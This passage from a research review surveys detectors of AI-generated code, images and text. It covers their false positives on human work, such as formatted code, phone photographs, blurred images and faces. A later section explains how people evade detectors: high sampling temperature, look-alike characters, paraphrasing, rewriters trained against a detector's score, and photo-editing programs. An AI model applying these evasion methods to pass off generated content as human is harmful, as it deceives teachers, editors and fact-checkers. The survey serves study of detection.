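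Layout was far less informative in Xu and colleagues' data, where a classifier that used only whitespace averaged an AUROC of 0.60. That classifier had fewer features, but the difference in data probably contributed to the lower score too. Nirob and colleagues took their training and test programs from the *Droid* collection (Orel, Paul and colleagues, 2025), whose human code comes from GitHub, programming contests and research repositories. If the human and machine programs mix these sources differently, a classifier can use indentation to distinguish the sources rather than human from machine authorship. Xu and colleagues reduced this problem by pairing each human file with a machine version of the same program.

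Formatters such as Black for Python and Prettier for JavaScript rewrite a program's layout in a standard style. After formatting, human and machine code would have much the same indentation and blank lines, which are among the features the random forest used most. A layout detector trained mainly on unformatted human code might also flag the code of people who use a formatter. Nirob and colleagues report no test on reformatted code.

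Layout can be an unreliable sign of AI-written code. DetectCodeGPT, a version of DetectGPT that changes spacing and line breaks, had an average AUROC of 0.77 on MBPP and 0.73 on APPS in tests by Ashkenazi and colleagues, but 0.52 on Xu and colleagues' newer code.

Formatters should interfere less with detectors that use the tokens themselves. When Xu and colleagues removed all indentation, blank lines and extra spaces, the mean AUROC of their token score fell only from 0.838 to 0.802. Removing comments had a larger practical effect, reducing the share of AI-involved files caught at a 1% false-positive rate from 47% to 21%. Comments alone gave a higher AUROC (0.787) than code alone (0.744).

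The detector thus relied partly on the prose that accompanies the code. A style guide that requires a neat explanatory comment above every function could therefore make a person's file look more like a model's. Style guides often also prescribe how to write names, which removes some of the few choices that syntax leaves open. None of these studies measured how following a style guide affects false positives.

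### Human code that every detector got wrong

*AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) contains two million programs in nine languages, with AI-written code from 77 models. In Task 1, detectors train on solutions to algorithmic problems in Python, Java and C++. They must then distinguish human-written from AI-written code in other languages and other domains, namely research code and general-purpose software.

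The benchmark uses macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for human and machine code. Random guessing would score 45.7 out of 100, but Fast-DetectGPT scored 45.0 and the best of six neural classifiers scored 34.1. Average macro F1 fell from 63 on familiar languages and domains to 42 when only the language was new and 20 when only the domain was new.

All the models labelled certain human programs as AI, but no AI program was mislabelled by all of them. Orel and colleagues take this to mean that detectors identify AI code well but handle the diversity of human code poorly. The second finding may be an artefact, however. Six of the simpler classifiers scored exactly 18.02, the score a classifier would get on this test by giving every program the less common label. If the error analysis included these six, that label must have been AI, because every model labelled some human programs as AI.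 The six would then have labelled every AI program correctly, so no AI program could have been mislabelled by all the models.

The researchers inspected the human programs that every model misclassified as AI-written and found no consistent signs of AI style, such as boilerplate or wordy comments. They concluded that these programs differed from the human code in the training data. The neural classifiers had relied heavily on contest templates, such as `#include` lines and a class called `Solution`, and in new domains, explanatory words or comment marks often led them to mislabel human code as AI-written. These classifiers seem to have flagged people for writing unlike contest programmers, whereas perplexity detectors wrongly flag people for writing predictably.

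### False positives on boilerplate and beginners' code

Professional programmers also write formulaic code, such as tests and boilerplate. In *AI Code in the Wild* (2025), Wang, Yu and colleagues ran a combined detector on the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects, and the code it labelled as AI was concentrated in tests, documentation and boilerplate. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) also found that most code flagged as AI was in test cases. Developers may well use AI mainly for such work, but detectors could produce the same pattern by mistaking formulaic human code for AI. Wang and colleagues validated their detector on known human code, but all of it dated from 2008 to 2010, so good results could partly reflect changes in programming habits since then.

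There is little evidence on how often current detectors wrongly flag beginners' code. The largest relevant test, *Assessing AI Detectors in Identifying AI-Generated Code* (Pan, Shin and colleagues, 2024), ran five detectors on up to 5,069 human Python solutions to interview questions and coding problems, and on ChatGPT's answers to the same problems. Many of the tasks resemble classroom exercises, though the human solutions were not necessarily by beginners.

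| Detector | Human code flagged as AI | ChatGPT code flagged as AI |
|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | 72% | 70% |
| Sapling | 52% | 73% |
| GLTR | 35% | 36% |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 9% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Only Sapling, a commercial detector, flagged ChatGPT's code much more often than human code. GPTZero had a low false-positive rate because it labelled almost everything human. All five are text detectors, and the versions tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of how well current detectors designed for code perform.

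Tests on real student work are small or indirect. *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI* (2025) cites a study in which Orenstrakh and colleagues ran eight detectors on 124 student submissions from before ChatGPT and 40 ChatGPT samples. The detectors were significantly less accurate on code than on English prose.

Racovan, May and colleagues (2026), in *Argus*, scored six years of homework from a C programming course at Purdue University. Their system doesn't rely on predictability, because it looks for language features the course has not taught and for large blocks of code that appear suddenly. Average scores were 1.1 in 2020 and 0.5 in 2022, before students had widespread access to capable coding assistants. The average in 2026 was 11.9. The low early averages are reassuring, but they don't give a false-positive rate, because a few honest students could still have had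 high scores.

In 2026, staff reviewed the 150 students with the highest scores and found too little evidence against four of them. Some of the four had pasted code from the assignment itself, and others seemed to have programmed before. Four in 150 can't be treated as an error rate, because nobody could check independently whether the other 146 had used AI.

The large benchmarks, *Droid* and *AICD Bench*, exclude programs with fewer than six lines to avoid trivial examples, so they don't cover functions as short as `add_up`, which has five.

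## Detecting AI-generated images

A language model gives every token a probability, and detectors for text and code compute their scores from those probabilities. Most image generators don't provide them. The usual kind, a diffusion model, starts with random noise and removes it in many small steps until a picture remains, but this process doesn't output a probability for the finished picture. Anyone who wants to measure an image's predictability must therefore choose a model to do it with. A generated image should be predictable under a model of generated images and surprising under a model of photographs, so the choice of model determines whether a detector should flag low surprise or high.

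### Peaks in a generator's distribution

Mitchell and colleagues based DetectGPT on the idea that machine text sits near a local peak of a model's probability. Brokman, Giloni and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to images in *Manifold Induced Biases for Zero-shot and Few-shot Detection of Generated Images*. They treat the log-probability learned by a diffusion model as a landscape, where each point is a possible image and more probable images are higher. Denoising tends to move an image uphill, so a generated image should end up near a local peak. A real photograph never went through this process, so it may just as well lie on a slope.

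The top of a bump need not be the mode, the single most probable output, so the idea is compatible with the fact that random samples are almost never the mode.

A diffusion model doesn't give the height of the landscape, but it does give the slope. Let x̃ be an image with noise added, α the amount of noise, and f(x̃) the model's estimate of the clean image. Then

∇ log p(x̃) ≈ ( √(1 − α) f(x̃) − x̃ ) / α

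The left-hand side is the gradient, an arrow that points in the steepest uphill direction and is longer where the slope is steeper. The detector uses it as follows:

1. It adds random noise of a fixed size to the image several times. The noisy copies all lie on a sphere around the original.
2. The diffusion model estimates the gradient g at each copy.
3. The detector calculates two quantities:

   D = average of ‖g‖ over the sphere

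   κ = −(average of ∇ · (g / ‖g‖) inside the sphere)

4. It flags the image as generated if κ − D is high.

D is the average steepness, which should be low near a rounded summit. The curvature κ measures how much the uphill arrows converge. A standard theorem lets the detector calculate κ from the arrows on the sphere, without using any points inside it.

If you walk 100 metres from a summit in any direction, uphill points straight back to where you started, so κ is high. On an even hillside, uphill is the same compass direction everywhere, so it points towards your starting point from below and away from it from above. These cancel, and κ is zero. If you start at the bottom of a hollow, uphill points away from your starting point whichever way you walk, so κ is negative.

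To check that a diffusion model's samples fall near peaks in the probability distribution it has learned, Brokman and colleagues trained a small model on artificial data with three peaks, and its samples did end up near them. On about 200,000 images from 20 generators, their method beat earlier zero-shot detectors. It used a pre-trained diffusion model to judge images from many other generators, so it relies on those images also falling near that model's peaks.

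### Surprise under a model of photographs

An earlier detector, ZED, measures images against real photographs instead. Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues (2024) built it in *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* from a lossless image coder, a program that shrinks image files without losing any detail. The coder, which learned from real images only, predicts each pixel and uses few bits for the ones it predicts well. The number of bits needed to code a pixel is therefore its surprisal.

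The coder first shrinks the picture by averaging each block of four pixels, then predicts the original pixels from the smaller version. If a block averages 101 and its first three pixels are 100, 102 and 98, the fourth must be 104, so the coder only has to predict three pixels per block. It repeats this at three resolutions.

A high coding cost alone would be poor evidence, because a photograph of a crowd costs more than one of a blue sky whoever or whatever made it. ZED therefore subtracts the cost that the coder expected, which is the entropy of its prediction for each pixel:

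coding-cost gap = surprisal − entropy, averaged over the image

Suppose a photo of a real crowd takes 5.1 bits per pixel to encode, compared with an expected 5.0, and a generated image of a sky takes 1.4, compared with an expected 1.0. The sky is more suspicious, although it takes fewer bits, because it exceeds its expected value by 0.4, a larger gap than the crowd's 0.1.

Fast-DetectGPT also compares surprisal with entropy, but it flags text whose surprisal is unusually low for its entropy, whereas ZED flags images whose surprisal is unusually high. The directions differ because a language model's probabilities resemble those of machine-written text, while the probabilities from ZED's coder resemble those of photographs.

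A mismatch between image and coder can make the gap between surprisal and entropy negative. An all-heads run from a coin biased toward heads, for example, has a surprisal below the coin's entropy. A generated image that is much smoother than the coder predicts could also have a negative gap. Cozzolino and colleagues expected the gap to be positive on average. It was larger for the three families of generated images they plotted than for real images, most clearly at full resolution. A single statistic of this kind gave an AUROC above 0.95 for several generators that were recent in 2024, including versions of DALL·E and Midjourney.

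### Reconstruction and noise

Many diffusion models remove noise from a compressed version of the picture, and a network called a decoder then turns the result into pixels. The decoder is half of an autoencoder, and the other half, the encoder, does the compressing. If a generated image is put through the same autoencoder, it should hardly change, because the decoder can already produce it. A photograph should change more. AEROBLADE, which Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer introduced in 2024, measures how different an image looks from its reconstruction by the autoencoder and flags the image as generated if the difference is small.

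Researchers have disagreed about the direction of this score. Cozzolino and colleagues state that autoencoders reconstruct generated images better than real ones, and later measurements support them. Brokman and colleagues state the opposite, reasoning that an autoencoder trained on real images should reconstruct real images better.

RIGID, another 2024 method, adds faint noise to an image and measures how much its embedding changes. The embedding is a list of numbers that summarises the image's content, produced by DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model. The method is based on the assumption that noise changes the embedding of a real photograph less than that of a generated image.

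### A score that points both ways

*How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (Zhou and Wang, June 2026) tested its own versions of the two methods on 800 real photographs and 700 generated images, 100 from each of seven generators. The table gives the AUROC for each generator, with separate reconstruction results for images resized to a standard size and images cropped at their original resolution.

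| Generator | Reconstruction, resized | Reconstruction, original resolution | Noise sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 0.911 | 0.528 | 0.931 |
| VQDM | 0.649 | 0.664 | 0.834 |
| GLIDE | 0.983 | 0.922 | 0.822 |
| ADM | 0.772 | 0.697 | 0.816 |
| Midjourney | 0.834 | 0.989 | 0.587 |
| Wukong | 0.822 | 0.853 | 0.445 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.807 | 0.840 | 0.408 |

The noise score was excellent at detecting BigGAN's images, but it tended to rate images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Wukong, a related model, as more likely to be real than actual photographs. On a scale where 1 means that noise didn't change the embedding at all, real photographs averaged 0.947, BigGAN's images 0.811 and Stable Diffusion's 0.957, so noise changed the embeddings of Stable Diffusion's images less than those of real photographs.

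A sign error in the code can't explain this result, since it would have affected all seven generators. Flipping the score would raise Stable Diffusion's AUROC only to 0.592 and would lower BigGAN's to 0.069.

The direction also changed with the strength of the noise. These figures come from a separate run, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Noise level | BigGAN | Midjourney | Wukong | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
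|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.967 | 0.787 | 0.598 | 0.534 |
| 0.05 | 0.933 | 0.589 | 0.444 | 0.405 |
| 0.10 | 0.851 | 0.500 | 0.371 | 0.336 |
| 0.30 | 0.446 | 0.341 | 0.169 | 0.149 |

The score separated real from generated images in the expected direction for all seven generators at the lowest level, but in the reverse direction for six of them at the highest. For Stable Diffusion, reversing the score would raise the AUROC from 0.149 to 0.851, but an operator would have to know in advance that the suspect images came from that generator.

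Zhou and Wang suggest that Stable Diffusion's decoder produces locally smooth pictures whose embeddings change little when noise is added, while models such as BigGAN leave fine patterns that noise disrupts. This explanation is consistent with their data, but they did not test it.

The reconstruction score always differed between real and generated images in the expected direction, but how well it separated them depended on details that are easy to overlook. Resizing the images raised BigGAN's AUROC from 0.528 to 0.911 and lowered Midjourney's from 0.989 to 0.834. Replacing the network that measures visual difference raised the overall AUROC from 0.740 to 0.825. File formats also distorted the results, because the real images had started as JPEG files and the generated ones as PNG. With one version of the score, heavy JPEG compression seemed to improve detection. About half of that improvement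 disappeared when Zhou and Wang first saved every image in the same format, and nearly all the rest came from BigGAN.

The audit covers one benchmark and fairly old generators. It used 100 images from each generator, so small differences between them mean little. The reversal on Stable Diffusion is more reliable because it persisted after the format correction and in repeated runs.

### Phone photographs

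All these methods also depend on a reliable standard for what a real photograph looks like, and cameras have changed. Keuper and Keuper (2025), in *Deepfakes*, argue that modern phones compute pictures more than they record them. A phone may merge a burst of exposures, combine images from several lenses, and use neural networks to brighten a dark scene or remove noise. Some of these networks closely resemble image generators. A detector that flags the traces neural networks leave may therefore flag ordinary phone pictures, which could discredit genuine evidence.

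Benchmarks would rarely reveal this. Keuper and Keuper reviewed 15 and found that eight took their real photographs from ImageNet, a collection from 2009, so they tested several detectors on a few dozen unprocessed RAW files from an iPhone 13 mini and an iPhone 15 Pro. One detector, which looks for patterns in an image's frequencies, correctly classified as real every well-lit picture from the 13 mini, but only half of the poorly lit ones and none from the 15 Pro. Three others made few or no errors on the 13 mini pictures. The sample is tiny, and the file format may explain some of the errors, since the benchmark photographs were all JPEGs.

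In September 2026, von Stryk and Keuper tested the idea on a much larger scale in *LAION-Mobile*. They searched a public index of web images for files whose metadata named a smartphone maker. After removing screenshots, drawings and other non-photographs, they had 935,399 pictures. They ran 11 published detectors and their own variant of RIGID on a sample of 9,115 pictures, except for one slow detector, which they ran on 738. They counted a picture as real if a camera had captured a physical scene, however much the phone had processed it.

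Because the set contains no generated images, Von Stryk and Keuper used other data to choose each detector's threshold. They set it so that the share of real images the detector flagged equalled the share of generated images it missed. They did this once on images from ProGAN, an early generator, and once on a 2026 benchmark of recent AI images. The table shows seven of the detectors.

| Detector | AUROC on recent AI images | Phone photos flagged, ProGAN threshold | Phone photos flagged, 2026 threshold |
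|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 0.600 | 0.2% | 39.1% |
| RIGID | 0.596 | 97.9% | 58.2% |
| AEROBLADE | 0.587 | 94.6% | 51.5% |
| CLIP-RB | 0.517 | 6.1% | 42.9% |
| IAPL | 0.505 | 2.1% | 89.3% |
| CNNDetection | 0.471 | 10.5% | 17.4% |
| Effort | 0.457 | 3.6% | 91.3% |

Five of these detectors flagged few phone photographs with the ProGAN threshold but between 17% and 91% with the newer one. RIGID and AEROBLADE flagged nearly all of the photographs with the ProGAN threshold and about half with the newer one.

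Much of this comes from where the thresholds are set. A detector with an AUROC of 0.6 hardly distinguishes recent AI images from real ones, so a threshold that makes its two error rates equal must make both high. If its scores follow bell curves of equal spread, it wrongly flags about 43% of the benchmark's own real images. UnivFD's 39% on phone photographs is no worse than that. For IAPL and Effort, the same calculation predicts about 50%, but they flagged about 90% of the phone photographs, so these photographs do score as more artificial than the benchmark's real images on those two detectors.

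A stricter threshold would flag fewer real pictures, but it would also catch few of the AI ones. When von Stryk and Keuper allowed each detector to flag 5% of the benchmark's real images, the best one caught 13.5% of the AI images.

Phones that process photographs more heavily did not generally produce more false alarms, which also counts against the simple explanation that neural processing causes them. Only two of the 12 detectors flagged heavily processed photographs more often, while four flagged them significantly less often and six showed no clear difference. Newer phones may remove the noise that some detectors mistake for a sign of AI. Poor light made little difference to ten of the detectors. However, AIDE, which also uses image frequencies, flagged a share of photographs about 25 percentage points higher in very low light, consistent with the result from the 13 mini.

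Von Stryk and Keuper's collection includes hardly any current phones, so they don't conclude that phone processing is harmless. Of the 675,816 pictures whose phone model they could date, 212 came from phones released in 2021 or later. The "heavily processed" photographs all came from phones of 2018 to 2020, which mostly combined several exposures and did not invent texture. They also point out that metadata can be copied or forged, so some of the "real" photographs may not be real. A threshold chosen on one dataset, they add, may not suit another. Their results show that these detectors are unreliable on phone photographs, but they don't show that the phones cause the errors.

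### Blurred photographs and autoencoder traces

A detector that relies on reconstruction can wrongly flag a slightly blurred photograph as AI-generated, even if no neural network has processed it. The photograph has little fine detail, so an autoencoder reproduces it well, and the detector treats accurate reconstruction as a sign of AI. A restricted vocabulary causes roughly the same problem for an essay by making its words easier to predict.

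Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, measured the effect in November. Each detector's threshold was set to flag 5% of ordinary photographs. Pandey then mildly blurred real photographs and counted how many each detector flagged. The table also shows how many generated images each detector caught in GenImage, a standard benchmark, and in Chameleon, a collection of images from the web.

| Detector | Blurred real photos flagged, GenImage | AI images caught, GenImage | AI images caught, Chameleon |
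|---|---|---|---|
| AEROBLADE | 48.0% | 56.8% | 5.2% |
| RIGID | 19.2% | 32.1% | 4.6% |
| Déjà VAE, no training | 5.5% | 43.6% | 27.7% |
| Déjà VAE, trained | 5.0% | 87.5% | 33.9% |
| SimLBR | 4.2% | 85.3% | 84.0% |

AEROBLADE flagged blurred photographs almost as often as it flagged AI images. SimLBR avoided the problem, but its developers trained it on 162,000 generated images.

Déjà VAE is Pandey's own tool for studying reconstruction. The untrained version passes an image through an autoencoder and compares the original with the copy in the middle layers of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, rather than pixel by pixel. In those layers, a blurred photograph looks less like a generated image than the sharp original does. The trained version learns from 5,000 photographs, each in three forms: the original, its autoencoder copy labelled as fake, and a blurred version labelled as real. The blurred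 version has lost as much detail as the copy, so the detector can't just learn that smooth pictures are fake. Including the blurred versions in training reduced the share of blurred photographs it flagged from 29.8% to 5.0%. Because the detector tolerates blur, however, blurring a generated image can also hide it.

Photographs online may be compressed as well as blurred. In a smaller test, Pandey re-saved real photographs as JPEGs at quality 75 without changing the detection thresholds. Trained versions of Déjà VAE then flagged 15% to 19% of them as AI-generated, instead of 5%.

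Reconstruction also depends on exactly which autoencoder the detector uses. On a benchmark of more recent generators, Pandey compared generated images with real photographs of the same size. The untrained method caught 94% to 100% of images from four versions of Stable Diffusion when it used the decoder that had produced them, but only 7% to 42% when it used a nearly identical version. The official files for one of the four, Stable Diffusion XL, include two autoencoders whose weights differ only slightly. The method caught 7% of the model's images with one and 100% with the other, though Pandey identified the matching autoencoder only after the first had failed. For text, by contrast, Mireshghallah and colleagues found that the scoring model's resemblance to the generator mattered little.

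None of the eight autoencoders matched the web images in Chameleon, where the best caught 37%. The people who made those images may have used other autoencoders, and websites resize and compress pictures, which weakens the trace an autoencoder leaves. Chameleon is also flawed because all 14,863 of its real images are exactly 500 pixels wide, compared with one of its 11,170 generated images, so a program could separate them almost perfectly by width alone. The detectors that Pandey tested resize or crop every image first and gained little from the difference in width, but other detectors might gain more.

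### Average faces and human judges

People also use typicality to judge whether a picture is real, but they may take it as evidence that the picture is real, whereas a detector takes it as evidence of AI. In *AI Hyperrealism* (2023), Miller, Steward and colleagues showed 124 White American adults photographs of real White faces and faces made by StyleGAN2, a generator from before diffusion models became common. Participants judged 65.9% of the AI faces to be human, but only 51.1% of the real ones. Their answers separated the two groups to some extent, but in the wrong direction, like a detector with an AUROC below 0.5. Participants who made the most errors on AI faces also tended to be the most confident.

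Miller and colleagues explain this with face-space, a theory that the mind represents each face by how far it differs from an average face. Ordinary faces cluster near the centre, and distinctive ones lie further out. A generator learns the most common features best, so its faces should fall near the centre, where they look familiar and therefore real. About 69% of StyleGAN2's training faces were White, which could make its White faces especially average. Miller and colleagues reanalysed an earlier dataset in which participants judged 69.5% of White AI faces to be human, compared with 52.2% of real White faces. For other faces, both rates were close to 50%.

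Faces from StyleGAN3, a later generator, also fooled people. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025), untrained people of ordinary ability identified only 30% to 31% of these faces as AI. Super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, identified 41%.

The effect disappeared with diffusion images in a June 2026 study. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues showed 172 people 20 real faces and 20 from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model. Participants called about 74% of the real faces real, compared with 43% of the synthetic ones. They also rated the real faces slightly less distinctive, averaging 3.05 out of 5 compared with 3.18 for the synthetic faces.

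Diffusion models may produce more varied faces, but the two experiments differed in other ways. Ivory and colleagues used faces of four ethnic groups, and more than half of their participants were Black. They showed everyone labelled examples before the test. The result shows that people don't always find AI faces more real than human ones, but it doesn't show that the generator is the reason.

Averageness may explain less than Miller and colleagues thought. In *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, Ivory and Nightingale (2026) located 478 points on each of 1,200 faces and measured how far each face was from the average real face of the same sex and ethnic group. The StyleGAN2 and Firefly faces were both slightly more average than the real ones. But within each of the 24 groups defined by source, sex and ethnicity, more average faces were neither easier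 nor harder to classify correctly. The measure covers only facial geometry, so a face might still look average because of its skin or lighting.

*Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (2026) reports that participants recognised AI faces better than human ones in a memory test. This casts doubt on Miller and colleagues' suggestion that AI faces seem real partly because they are less memorable.

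Some people treat averageness in a face as a sign of AI. In *Too good to be true* (2026), neural networks for face recognition placed AI faces closer than real ones to the centre of face-space, which represents the average face. Super-recognisers were more likely to call a face AI the closer it was to the centre, but other participants showed no such pattern. According to ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*, super-recognisers were modestly better than other participants at spotting AI faces, and some of the others outperformed them.

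## Evading detectors by adding noise

A few very unlikely tokens can raise a text's perplexity a lot. Suppose a machine-written text has 200 tokens that average 3 bits each, and someone replaces 10 of them with tokens of 13 bits. If the other 190 still average 3 bits, the new average is

(190 × 3 + 10 × 13) / 200 = 3.5 bits

The perplexity rises from 2³ = 8 to 2^3.5, or about 11.3, although 95% of the text is unchanged. A detector with a threshold of 10 would flag the original and pass the altered version. Scattered unlikely tokens also make surprisal less even, so burstiness scores tend to move closer to those of human writing.

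This arithmetic leaves out the effect on later tokens. An odd word usually makes the next few words harder to predict too. But if the odd word recurs, the model soon assigns it a higher probability.

### Sampling more unlikely tokens

The simplest source of noise is the decoding software. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) took 2,000 human texts and had Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, write a counterpart to each with 37 decoding settings.

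| Source of the text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 4.1 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 11.1 |
| People | 14.3 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 19.1 |
| Sampling from the full distribution | 38.1 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 612 |
| Temperature 1.2 | 7,049 |

As the temperature rises from 0.7 to 1, AI text goes from far more predictable than human writing to less predictable. Depending on the settings, the AUROC of leading detectors ranged from 0.99 down to 0.01. At 0.01, a detector almost always scores human writing as more likely to be AI-generated than actual AI text.

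The highest temperatures produced nonsense, which would evade a detector but be obvious to a reader. Some of the average perplexities are also erratic. One sampling method gave 6.5, 307 and 19.7 at three neighbouring settings, so a few extreme texts probably distort some of the averages.

### Substitution and paraphrase

Another kind of noise replaces letters with look-alikes from other alphabets. The text looks the same to a reader, but a language model processes it as unusual tokens. Xu and colleagues tested one such method on commercial detectors in their study of base models. It slightly raised the probability of human authorship that Pangram reported and hardly affected GPTZero.

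Paraphrasing changes the words themselves. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, generated 1,000 news passages with a version of GPT-2 and had a small paraphrasing model reword them sentence by sentence. The rewording lowered DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.965 to 0.598. This drop is expected, because DetectGPT flags text near a peak of the source model's probability, and a different model chose the new wording.

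A trained classifier held up better. At a 1% false-positive rate, the larger of OpenAI's GPT-2 detectors caught all the passages before paraphrasing and about 92% afterwards. When the attacker could try ten paraphrases of each passage and keep the one that scored best, the detector still caught 80%. Sadasivan and colleagues suspect that trained detectors did well partly because they had been trained on the same human-written articles.

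*DUPE* (Weichert and Dimobi, 2024) tested two commercial detectors on ChatGPT essays before and after ChatGPT had rewritten them to be less predictable. ZeroGPT does not disclose its method, but it seemed to rely on predictability, since its scores tracked perplexity fairly closely. GPTZero had stopped using perplexity in 2023. After the rewriting, ZeroGPT's miss rate rose from 19% to 90%, and GPTZero's from 2.5% to 22.5%. ZeroGPT also flagged 25% of 212 essays that students wrote between 2004 and 2009, while GPTZero flagged none.

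If an AI probability below 50% counts as a miss, GPTZero missed 51% of AI texts rewritten in a more informal style. But GPTZero also gives each text a label, and it labeled only one of 400 AI texts "human".

Xu and colleagues reported that, by May 2026, asking a model for a simple paraphrase did little to evade GPTZero or Pangram. Their own tool did much better. It builds on the finding that these detectors rate base-model continuations as human. They lightly trained models to turn AI paraphrases back into the human originals, then ran each text through a trained model up to ten times. With each round, the detectors rated the text as more human, but its meaning drifted further from the original. The tool seems to work by removing an AI assistant's writing habits, and it was not trained to add noise.

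### Rewriting trained against a detector

A developer can also use a detector's score as a training signal. In *AuthorMist*, David and Gervais (2025) trained six versions of a small language model to rewrite AI text, each against a different detector. The reward was one minus the detector's estimated probability that AI wrote the text. To keep the writing fluent, they also penalized each version for moving away from the original model.

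David and Gervais measured perplexity with GPT-2. Human texts had medians of about 50 to 75 and ordinary AI texts about 25 to 40. Rewritten texts from the two versions trained against the detectors Originality.ai and HelloSimpleAI reached 300 to 400. That is at least four times the human median, though David and Gervais describe the added unpredictability as mimicking human writing.

The AUROC figures for the version trained against Originality.ai show the effect of this overshoot.

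| Detector | Ordinary AI text | Rewritten text |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Originality.ai | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Winston | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Sapling | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| HelloSimpleAI | 0.59 | 0.07 |

After rewriting, three detectors still ranked most pairs correctly and three ranked most pairs the wrong way round. The average AUROC of 0.49 is therefore misleadingly close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Anyone who knew that the texts had been through this rewriter could reverse HelloSimpleAI's scores and get an AUROC of 0.93.

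On average, the detectors classified 95% of the rewritten texts as human, but this figure may overstate the effect of rewriting because OpenAI's detector had also classified all the ordinary AI texts as human.

*StyleShield* (2026) reports a milder overshoot. Its rewritten text had a perplexity of about 21, compared with 16.5 for human text and 10.7 for the original AI text. Stripped-down versions of the system produced less fluent text, with perplexities of 100 to 133.

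### Catching text that is too surprising

A detector that flags only low perplexity will pass any text that is surprising enough, including gibberish. Adding an upper limit fixes this. Given the perplexities David and Gervais measured, a limit of 200 would flag a rewritten text that scored 300 and should pass most human-written texts.

A perplexity limit on the whole text can miss noise confined to a few places, so some filters check short stretches instead. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) slides a ten-token window along the text and flags the text if the perplexity in any window is too high. This filter was meant to catch phrases inserted to win a better mark from an AI judge. It caught 95% to 100% of the texts altered by four such methods, but only 49% of those that a fifth method had made wordier.

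In the 200-token example, a window with one 13-bit token averages 4 bits, a perplexity of 16, and a window with two averages 5 bits, a perplexity of 32. Both stand out more than the whole text, whose perplexity rises only from 8 to 11.3. But people also write things to which a model assigns low probability, such as rare surnames, dialect and spelling mistakes. An upper limit on perplexity therefore risks wrongly flagging a different group of honest writers.

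A classifier can use features other than surprisal, so it may recognise rewritten text whose perplexity looks human. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) tested this in November on 92 passages of US federal agency prose. Language models rewrote the passages in a stereotypically AI style, then an open "humanizer", a model built to make AI text look human, rewrote those drafts. The table gives AUROC against the human originals and the share caught at a 5% false-positive rate.

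| Detector | AUROC, AI-styled drafts | AUROC, humanized text | Humanized text caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.94 | 0.86 | 57% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.57 | 0.69 | 20% |
| Binoculars | 0.54 | 0.65 | 8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 0.44 | 0.66 | 20% |
| RADAR | 0.72 | 0.65 | 5% |

Jev is a general-purpose model that returns a probability for each answer to a multiple-choice question, in this case who had produced the text. It did far better than the other four, but with a threshold of 0.5 for AI probability, it flagged 24% of the human originals. Wang and colleagues had to set a stricter threshold to reduce that to 5%, and Jev then missed 43% of the humanized text.

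Humanizing the drafts made them easier for Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars to detect. Both detectors had done badly on the original drafts, with AUROCs of 0.37 and 0.39 on those by 2026 models. A rewrite can therefore help a detector that tended to rate AI text as more human than human writing.

Experienced readers are another defence. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025), expert readers listed the clues they used to spot AI writing, and researchers then told OpenAI's o1-pro to avoid them. Many automatic detectors performed considerably worse on the resulting articles, but the experts as a group were not fooled.

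### What rewriting does to the meaning

Overall, paraphrased text loses little content or quality. Sadasivan and colleagues asked people to rate passages that one of two models had paraphrased up to five times. The raters gave high marks for preserving content to 70% of one model's paraphrases and 83% of the other's, and high marks for grammar and quality to 89% and 88%. A question-answering model also did almost as well with the paraphrases as with the originals.

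A rewrite can score well overall and still contain false details. In one example from Xu and colleagues, a news story mentions that London's police faced criticism in 2016. Ten rounds of rewriting changed the year to 2018, but the model that scored meaning gave the result 9 out of 10. The probability of human authorship rose from 0% to 100% on both GPTZero and Pangram. David and Gervais also report similarity scores above 0.94 but occasional changes in meaning, especially in technical text.

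Wang and colleagues checked whether 11 commercial humanizers preserved numbers, names and quoted phrases. Depending on the tool, at least one of these was changed or dropped in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Many of the quoted phrases were sample wordings or rhetorical questions, which a tool can reword without making the text false. For numbers and names alone, the range was 11% to 58%, with ten of the 11 tools at 20% or above. The sample was small, at 20 documents per tool, and AI systems rather than people checked the accuracy of the program that counted the changes.

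Tools that evaded detection better tended to preserve fewer details, but the correlation was −0.46 with a confidence interval from −0.65 to 0.08, so the true correlation could be zero. The two tools that evaded detection least still altered details in 55% and 45% of documents.

### Grain, blur and recompression

Image detectors face similar changes. *WildFakeToolBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) collected advice on editing photographs and evading detectors from 220 public web pages. A language model turned the advice into 156 small programs that add film grain, adjust colours, resize pictures or imitate a scanned print. No detector influenced how the programs were built.

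Li and colleagues ran the programs on 105 images from five generators and tested six detectors. They tried each program at five settings and counted a success if any result passed as real without distorting the image too much. The success rates cover only images the detector had caught before processing.

| Detector | Images caught before processing | Best program succeeded | Average program succeeded |
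|---|---|---|---|
| FakeVLM | 101 | 46% | 3% |
| SIDA-13B | 99 | 25% | 5% |
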